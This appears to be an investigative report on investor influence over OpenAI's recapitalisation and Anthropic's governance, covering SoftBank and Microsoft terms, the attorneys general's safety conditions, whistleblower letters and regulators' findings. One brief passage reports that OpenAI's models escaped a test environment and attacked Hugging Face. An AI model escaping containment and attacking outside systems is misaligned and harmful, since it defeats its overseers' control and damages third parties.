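On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and up to $30 billion in December. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment would shrink to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit.

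The financing was known internally as Project Sakura. GeekWire wrote that it could not proceed without the conversion, which slightly overstates the condition. OpenAI would still have received $20 billion in total, but missing the deadline could have cost it another $20 billion.

SoftBank's published condition was about how OpenAI divided its profits and did not mention the nonprofit's control. That may explain why SoftBank seemed calm when OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its finance chief said on an earnings call that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed". The Information reported that OpenAI thought ordinary stock would satisfy its commitments to SoftBank and another investor, Thrive Capital, and that it would also remove the caps on their returns. One investor called the revised plan the "best outcome given the parameters that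 exist right now".

Under the published terms, SoftBank pressed OpenAI to remove the limits on investors' profits, which OpenAI could do without weakening its safety oversight. The full investment contract might contain further conditions about governance.

### Microsoft's approval

The conversion also needed Microsoft's consent, because the approval rights from its 2019 investment covered changes to OpenAI's structure. Michael Wetter testified in his deposition that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and added, "We have no role, to be super clear." Asked whether the approval rights covered turning the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, he said they did.

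Both answers can be true, because this was one of the few large transactions that Microsoft could refuse.

SoftBank's deadline strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position. Every month of negotiation brought OpenAI closer to losing up to $20 billion, so Microsoft could have gained better terms by delaying its consent. None of the exhibits that GeekWire describes shows Microsoft threatening to delay, and it had reasons to want the deal done. Wetter told the jury in May 2026 that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, would be "upwards of $100 billion" by that June, and an OpenAI short of cash would have been less able to pay for using those data centres.

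OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to agree on final terms. Much of the bargaining was about what OpenAI was worth. Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion.

A lower valuation from Microsoft's bank could favor Microsoft, which did not yet own a percentage of OpenAI. Microsoft had a claim to profits up to the $92 billion in its 2023 board memo, a figure that California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* calls a "target redemption amount". The less OpenAI was worth, the larger the share the claim would represent. If the claim had been worth the full $92 billion at the time, it would have equalled 26 percent of OpenAI at Goldman's valuation and 52 percent at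 the top of Morgan Stanley's range. The real calculation was more complicated because the money was years away and other investors had claims too.

The memorandum set Microsoft's share at 32.5 percent. New investors then diluted it to about 27 percent. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent, so Microsoft ended up with slightly more ordinary stock than the charity that controls the company.

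Microsoft (2025) also reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. The new agreement also weakened the term that would have ended Microsoft's rights once OpenAI's board declared AGI. An independent panel would now have to verify the declaration, and most of the rights would continue even after that. The companies dropped the term in April 2026 and made OpenAI's revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026).

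This is the term Microsoft obtained that is most relevant to safety. A board that could end Microsoft's access once OpenAI reached AGI could, in principle, have kept OpenAI's most powerful systems out of commercial products.

### The letter to California's attorney general

OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, since either could have gone to court to block the conversion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

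On 15 May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter defending the revised plan. The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained it and quoted from it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). In much of the letter, the lawyers responded to Musk and to the coalitions of nonprofits and former employees campaigning against the restructuring.

The lawyers' most important statement about investor influence was that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest". According to Lovely, they gave OpenAI's unusual governance structure as the reason, but that explanation is his paraphrase, not a quotation. "Governance structure" could mean the nonprofit's power over the company, the profit caps, or both, and only the nonprofit's power had anything to do with safety. Fortune reported that investors did not want the board to endanger their money again,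 which suggests that the nonprofit's control was at least part of the reason.

Lovely treats the statement as a surprising admission and says it contradicts an earlier Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 investment round was oversubscribed. Both can be true, since a company can turn away eager investors while others refuse to take part. The statement was also not much of a concession, because the claim that the old structure frightened investors away supported OpenAI's request for permission to change it. The lawyers named no investor in the passages Lovely quotes.

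They also wrote that "Microsoft has never 'control[led]' OpenAI", either in its corporate governance or under antitrust law. Lovely doubts this because of Microsoft's part in Altman's reinstatement. The claim's accuracy depends on the meaning of control, since the transaction the letter defended needed Microsoft's approval.

Lovely's strongest argument is about the directors' legal duties. He quotes the old company's operating agreement, under which its duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". He says the lawyers acknowledged that the new corporation's directors would also have to weigh shareholders' interests. He infers that this change was probably one reason investors were more comfortable with the new plan. That is plausible, but he was writing five months before the attorneys general settled their conditions.

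### The conditions on safety oversight

OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum dated 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two attorneys general set nearly identical main conditions on safety.

- When the new corporation's directors decide safety and security questions, the mission is the only thing they may take into account, which rules out shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the corporation's founding certificate.
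- The Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, stays with the nonprofit. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.

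California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters, in line with its earlier practice. The state must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for itself. The nonprofit's power comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which its board may give up.

The first condition is meant to limit investor influence. If a model is ready for sale but the directors are unsure whether it is safe, they may not consider the revenue that a delay would cost, even if a large shareholder complains. The ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation would let them consider it.

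The published conditions leave a gap similar to the one in the India test. The committee oversees OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is neither, so it is unclear whether the committee could stop Microsoft from putting a model it already holds under its licence into a product. The companies' private contracts may deal with this.

The attorneys general also claim credit for preserving the nonprofit's control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI abandoned its first plan "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials have an incentive to claim credit, but OpenAI's chairman supports their account. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with their offices.

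### What investors obtained

The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the old structure, the first plan and the result. The group had campaigned against the conversion but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
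| Mission outranks profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's power | Controls management | Ordinary shareholder | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |
| Promise to assist a safer rival | In the charter | Not mentioned | Charter adopted, but not in the founding certificate |

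The restructuring gave shareholders other than the nonprofit a power to remove directors, which the attorneys general did not mention in their announcements. Removal takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and these shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the holdings of October 2025, a removal that the nonprofit opposed with its 26 percent would have needed Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders held only 47 percent. Not For Private Gain fears that shareholders could use the vote against directors who care too much about the mission. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements.

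The nonprofit will receive more stock if the corporation's shares rise at least tenfold within fifteen years, which Not For Private Gain thinks could make the nonprofit's directors favour speed over caution. The nonprofit already had a financial interest in OpenAI's success because it was due all profits above the caps, but the new arrangement adds a deadline.

SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its share on 26 December 2025, according to its law firm, Morrison Foerster. When SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion two months later, its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentioned only "customary closing conditions". SoftBank had fewer conditions to seek because the profit caps were already gone.

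### Whether safety policy changed

Records show that SoftBank's condition put pressure on OpenAI and that OpenAI recapitalised in response. Some of the resulting changes affect safety oversight. The mission no longer takes priority over profit in decisions that OpenAI does not class as safety decisions, and shareholders can vote out the directors who make the safety decisions. Nobody has published a record of which investor, if any, asked for either change.

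There is no comparable evidence about safety policy. OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not revised it between April 2025, six months before the recapitalisation, and September 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework that the group considers weaker, but wrote it to comply with Californian and European law.

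Kolter testified at the trial that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. As the committee's chair, he had an interest in showing that it worked, and the published account of his testimony does not identify the models or the reasons for the delays. Still, his testimony is some evidence that investors were not overriding the committee.

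It is harder to tell how closely the committee watches the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures of the same kind, and it found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help with oversight. The attorneys general had also required OpenAI to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, but OpenAI had not done so by September 2026.

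## Whistleblower letters and former employees' statements

OpenAI's lawyers responded to critics, including former employees, in their letter to California's attorney general. Since 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have published letters and resignation statements about safety. They often blame commercial pressure or the race between labs, but rarely name an investor.

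### The equity terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI could take equity away from former employees who criticised it. Staff received part of their pay in units that entitled them to a share of the capped-profit company's profits. The units vested, or became the employee's own, over several years. According to the news site Vox, which revealed the terms that month, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them from disclosing its existence and from ever disparaging the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then disparaged the company, could lose units that had already vested.

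Vox also found that OpenAI's documents let it exclude former employees from tender offers, the organised sales in which investors buy units from staff. The units were not traded on a stock exchange, so these sales were almost the only way to cash them in, and an excluded former employee could keep every unit but be unable to sell any.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024. The New York Times put the equity he was risking at about $1.7 million.

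On 18 May, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel units. Chief executives often sign documents without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew, but it made his account harder to believe. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman of misleading staff about the confidentiality agreements, according to The Decoder.

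OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

No published document suggests that an investor asked for these terms, but they worked because staff held a stake whose value depended on what investors would pay for it.

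### The letters of 2024

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same month. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a post that Fortune (2026) compared with later resignations, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. He knew of the shortage first-hand, but his post did not attribute it to Microsoft or any other investor.

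On 4 June, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who were still at OpenAI withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign openly.

The signers wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. OpenAI's profit cap and controlling nonprofit were such structures. The financial incentives could mean investor pressure, but they could equally mean sales, competition or staff equity. The letter names no investor or partner and describes no incident. Microsoft came up only in the interview that Kokotajlo, one of the signers, gave about the India test.

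Most of the letter concerns the right to speak. The signers asked companies to:

- stop using non-disparagement agreements against criticism about risk, and stop threatening vested equity;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let staff raise such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed.

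OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. A week earlier it had formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors, as VentureBeat reported.

The next complaint went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked its chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce the rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had already filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged, among other things, that OpenAI made staff give up the rewards the law offers whistleblowers and seek the company's consent before giving confidential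 information to federal authorities.

Outsiders cannot judge what the anonymous writers saw, but this matters less than usual because the allegations concern the wording of contracts, which OpenAI's staff would have received and the SEC could demand. The complaint was mainly about past agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) quotes its request for an investigation into OpenAI's "prior NDAs". OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

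Senators took up the complaint. Grassley (2024), a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and asked whether it would dedicate 20 percent of its computing to safety research. Altman posted on 1 August that OpenAI had voided the terms in May and that at least 20 percent would go to safety efforts "across the entire company". In July 2023, OpenAI had announced the 20 percent specifically for the problem Leike's team worked on. The new wording was easier to satisfy because much ordinary testing counts as a safety effort.

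### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024 asked to file an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) in Musk's lawsuit. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the motion for them, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Four of the twelve, including Kokotajlo, had signed the 2024 letter by name. The group also included Rosie Campbell, who later testified about the India test.

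Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes former OpenAI employees arguing that a restructuring that removed the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission". They also said that the nonprofit structure had been essential for attracting people who cared about safety. They knew this first-hand, because they were some of the people it had attracted, but they had not witnessed the negotiations with SoftBank and Microsoft over the conversion.

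Press coverage connected the brief with investors more directly than the published quotations do. Reuters' *OpenAI restructure* (2025) explained the dispute in its own words, saying that corporate leaders "want to give investors control". MLex's headline, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), names Microsoft, but Microsoft was a defendant and the brief opposed dismissing the suit, so the headline does not mean that the former employees had seen Microsoft do anything.

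OpenAI responded that nonprofit oversight would stay and that it needed the restructuring to secure funding, according to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Employees Back Musk's Lawsuit Against For-Profit Transition*. The company had been more open about what investors wanted than its critics were.

The judge refused to accept the brief. She was deciding whether Musk's claims were legally adequate, and found that the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions. Less than two weeks after the brief was filed, opponents of the restructuring, including Lessig and former employees, published the Not For Private Gain letter. They also shared it with OpenAI's nonprofit board, Fortune reported.

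### Resignations and a joint letter in 2026

In February 2026 two researchers resigned within days of each other. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years of guiding its safety policies and shaping how it built and priced its models. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, whose users confide their medical fears and relationship problems. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not. She wrote that the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). A few days earlier, Altman had defended ads as a way to serve people who cannot afford a subscription, in response to a mocking advertisement by Anthropic.

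Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues on 9 February that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* noted that he cited no specific incident or decision. He also said he had seen the problem in himself, which makes it less likely that he meant outside pressure.

CNN (2026) described these departures in the context of OpenAI and Anthropic's race to go public. That context reasonably fits Hitzig's worry about revenue, but she was predicting how OpenAI would behave, and neither she nor Sharma reported a request from an investor.

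On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a much larger group of employees from several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

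The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Around that time, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The statement says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It does not mention investors. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves an early copy of the list of signatories, with 1,134 signatures and 70 comments. Only one commenter, Toby Scales, a security executive at Google Cloud, mentioned the source of the labs' money. He wrote that "the demands of capital markets" must not be the only thing that shapes AI. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen from inside a lab that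 the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", but he was writing about competition.

Some signers worked for companies that invest in labs. The early list has 191 people from Google, an investor in Anthropic, and at least one each from Microsoft and Amazon. Most of them probably had nothing to do with those investments.

Jacob Coxon signed too. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. They were "gambling with our lives", he wrote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon had trained models at both companies over three years. In the translation of his post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, and that people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway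 because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

He was more careful in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His statement is therefore evidence of the mood inside two labs, not of a particular bad decision.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would vest, and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, and criticism could only lower its value. Employees with shares, like investors, have a financial interest in the lab, which may affect what they are willing to say even if no investor intervenes.

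Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in ...", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

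### Why investors seldom appear

Most of the people who wrote these statements were researchers. They could see a launch date move, a team close or a request for computing power fail, but they would not normally join calls with investors. If Microsoft had asked for an earlier launch, a researcher might have learned only that the date had changed. The insiders known to have learned something about investors' terms, such as Mira Murati and Dario Amodei, were closer to the deals.

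The law also affects what people complain about. The SEC protects investors, so a complaint to it has to describe a breach of securities rules. The 2024 complaint mentions investors as people whom restrictive agreements might stop from reporting problems. An investor who urges a company to launch sooner usually breaks no rule, so a lawyer would have little reason to include that in the complaint.

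A joint letter is also limited to what all its signers will accept. Workers at rival labs can all agree that competition is dangerous, but they would find it harder to agree on a sentence about Microsoft or Google, especially with chief executives among the signers and the companies endorsing the text.

Staff are generally willing to name outsiders who put pressure on their companies. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But that pressure was already public, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to loosen its limits. Investors make their requests in private, and they may also have made few requests about safety for staff to report.

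### Legal protection in December 2026

No single US law protects AI workers who report a danger. According to the 2024 letter, ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. California and the European Union have since narrowed that gap.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US securities laws | Staff of public and private companies who report to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law |
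| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected breaches of the law, to an agency or a manager |
| California's frontier AI act (SB 53), from January 2026 | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act from August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act |

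SB 53 comes closest to what the 2024 signers wanted. It forbids contracts that stop these employees from reporting such a concern to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with their directors.

The act still leaves out much of what the letters contain. It protects reports to officials and managers but not posts on X, and it covers only staff whose jobs involve critical safety risks. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high, at roughly more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Grassley introduced a federal bill for AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. If OpenAI goes public, the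 Sarbanes-Oxley Act will also protect its staff when they report fraud, including to their own managers, as it does for employees of other listed companies.

None of these laws makes an investor's request reportable in itself. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California may come closer, because it bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions. An employee who saw directors break this rule would have good reason to tell the attorney general. But Section 1102.5 might not protect that employee, because it covers breaches of laws and regulations, and this rule is in an agreement and the company's certificate of incorporation.

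## Anthropic's investors: a leaked memo, court filings and regulators' reports

Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and both rent computers to the company and sell access to its Claude models. No lawsuit like Musk's has made Anthropic executives' private emails public. Outsiders know about its investors from a leaked message to staff, papers from an antitrust case against Google, the findings of British and American regulators, and the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. These sources show much more about the investors' rights than about what they have asked for.

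### Amodei's message about Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The American Bazaar noted that Anthropic had previously declined money from Saudi Arabia. Amodei had argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly to avoid being overpowered.

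He changed course because of the amount of money involved. According to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, he put the capital available in the region at $100 billion or more and thought Anthropic needed it to stay at the frontier. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote. He called the benefit to authoritarian rulers "a real downside", but thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Anthropic would seek only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", which presumably meant that the Gulf investors would get no votes, board seats or say over its technology.

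Amodei was trying to persuade his employees, so he had a reason to make the need for money sound urgent. He had no such reason to exaggerate the harm, which makes his concessions about it more believable. The three outlets all took their quotations from WIRED, so they count as one source.

No investor asks for anything in the quoted passages. Amodei worked out for himself what Anthropic would have to give up to raise the money, and he gave up a rule about whom to take it from. This is the kind of investor influence in which a lab acts before anyone asks. It isn't an effect in the sense used for the OpenAI episodes, because choosing an investor is not a decision about testing, release or oversight.

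But if staying at the frontier justifies taking money from dictators, it might also justify safety concessions, such as a shorter test, when a large enough investor wants them. Purely financial terms give only partial protection, since an investor with no votes can still refuse to join the next funding round. Six years earlier, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei had objected to concessions that its chief executive made to an investor.

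### Shares without votes

The size of Google's stake in Anthropic became public in March 2025, when The New York Times reported on papers from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. The papers showed that Google owned 14 percent. It could own no more than 15 percent and had no votes, board seats or right to send an observer to board meetings, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Google had invested more than $3 billion and was due to add $750 million that September through convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares.

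Anthropic had submitted these papers itself, according to a passage of the Times article that the technology writer M. G. Siegler quotes. It had a strong reason to show how little control Google had, because the Justice Department had proposed forcing Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut ties, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. By the time the Times published its article, the Justice Department had dropped the proposal.

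Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had no stake in that case, had already confirmed the most important fact, that Google's shares carried no votes and Google had no right to put anyone on the board. The CMA reported this in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), published that December after it examined whether the deal counted as a merger. It left out the size of Google's holding at the companies' request, and the court papers later supplied it.

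Amazon's investment took a similar form. By March 2024 it had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon announced another $4 billion that November.

These terms are much weaker than Microsoft's 2019 terms, which gave Microsoft the right to block an OpenAI merger. The CMA found nothing in Google's computing, distribution and funding agreements that required Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting.

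### The right to be consulted

Google has a right to consult Anthropic's managers and advise them on "significant business issues". The right comes from a side letter, a separate agreement between a company and one investor. The two companies signed the first version in October 2022. In August 2024 they signed the latest version that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon, which had similar ones.

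| | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money invested by early 2025 | More than $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Votes | None | None from the shares its first notes convert into |
| Consultation | May consult, advise and raise concerns | May consult, advise and raise concerns |
| Rights the CMA blanked out entirely | Two items | One item, apparently with five parts |
| CMA's conclusion on influence | Not material | None reached |

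The CMA's descriptions of the issues on which Google and Amazon may consult are both redacted after the word "including", so readers cannot tell whether either list covers release dates or safety policies.

The right does not let either investor stop anything, but it guarantees them a private chance to apply pressure. Suppose Anthropic wanted to hold back a model for three months of extra testing and had to discuss the delay with Google. Google might oppose the delay because it would lose cloud sales and some of the value of its shares, or welcome it because its own model, Gemini, competes with Claude. The CMA similarly noted that some of Anthropic's other investors hold the same or similar rights and may not want what Google wants.

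In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to describe their partnerships. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company a right to advance notice of important decisions. Some cloud companies also received confidential figures on their partner's finances and customers, in one case because a contract required it. One cloud company saw its partner's revenue trend every week. An investor with that information could tell almost at once how much revenue a postponed launch was costing.

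The staff removed names and many details to protect trade secrets, so most of these findings could describe Google and Anthropic, Amazon and Anthropic, or Microsoft and OpenAI. They wrote that the partners had used their rights to differing extents, but the published version gives no example of an investor using a right to change a decision.

### The search for deference to Google

The CMA also asked whether Google had "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that lets British officials treat a deal as a merger. The test covers influence over a company's strategic direction as well as its prices and products. Under the CMA's guidance, officials may also consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with its investor.

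The regulators reviewed what they called a significant volume of Google's and Anthropic's internal documents. They found that the companies were in frequent contact, mostly on technical matters and about carrying out their computing and distribution agreements. They found no evidence that Anthropic was "in practice deferring to Google's interests" when it set its commercial policy, and no sign in the documents that Google was trying to influence that policy. Anthropic told them that, to its knowledge, nobody on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects some of its directors, had worked at Google.

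The regulators' findings are the best available evidence that a large investor did not steer a lab. The officials could demand documents, had no client to please, and looked for signs that the lab was anticipating the investor's wishes as well as following its orders. Anthropic's statement that it does not set its strategy around its investors' interests is much weaker evidence.

The finding has limits. The CMA was interested in competition and wrote about commercial policy, so its officials might not have noticed an investor's remark about a safety test. The inquiry was also a preliminary one, to decide whether the case deserved a deeper look, and it ended in November 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller.

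The CMA made no equivalent finding about Amazon. It ended its review because Anthropic's British sales were under £70 million and the two companies together supplied less than a quarter of any relevant British market, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence. It did write that rights like Amazon's could, in principle, contribute to such influence. Amazon has consistently denied having any. About eight weeks after the decision, Amazon announced its second $4 billion investment in Anthropic.

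### Dependence on cloud companies

Anthropic told one court that Google had no votes and that losing Google would do it grievous harm. The second statement shows how an investor without votes could still have influence, because a lab has a reason to avoid annoying a supplier it cannot easily replace.

The CMA thought Anthropic had avoided depending on a single company, since it bought computing from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. The FTC staff, who were also looking at OpenAI, were more worried. They noted that developers commit to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's services, and that leaving can be slow and expensive because software written for one company's chips may not run on another's. They also thought a developer might have to stay with a cloud company to receive its future investments.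 Having two suppliers reduces the risk, but a lab that is short of computing may find it hard to do without either.

The FTC staff described a contract term in at least one partnership that effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold itself, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. One cloud company listed the kinds of equal treatment it had sought and marked simultaneous release as its "core ask".

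The term has an obvious commercial purpose, but it could make a cautious launch harder. A lab might want to offer a risky model only through its own service for the first month, so that it could watch for misuse, and add the cloud companies later. Under this term it would have to launch on both at once or wait. The staff did not identify the partnership. Amazon and Anthropic are a plausible guess, because the CMA reported that Anthropic had made a long-term commitment to offer future models on Amazon's cloud. However, it did not mention the timing of launches.

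Anthropic has since come to depend less on investment and more on computing. Large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion it raised in May 2026, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to ABC Money's *Anthropic IPO Filing Edges Closer as $965bn AI Giant Submits S-1 Draft* (2026). Financial firms led the round. Anthropic has also signed computing contracts worth about $637 billion with seven named companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). That is almost five times the roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

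Anthropic can pay such bills only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, which gives it a reason to keep releasing better models even if no supplier asks and nobody sends an email like Altman's of 2021. But Anthropic also has power over its suppliers because it is a large customer. It expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, and Google would not want to lose that business over a launch date.

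### The prospectus and the Trust

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026 and made the full document public on 26 October. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company hoped to sell roughly $100 billion in shares, and people familiar with the plan expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At that valuation, public investors would buy about 5 to 7 percent of the company.

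The filing is good evidence of who holds which rights, because a company that misleads buyers about its share structure risks being sued. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes of stock.

- **Class A** is for the public and carries one vote a share.
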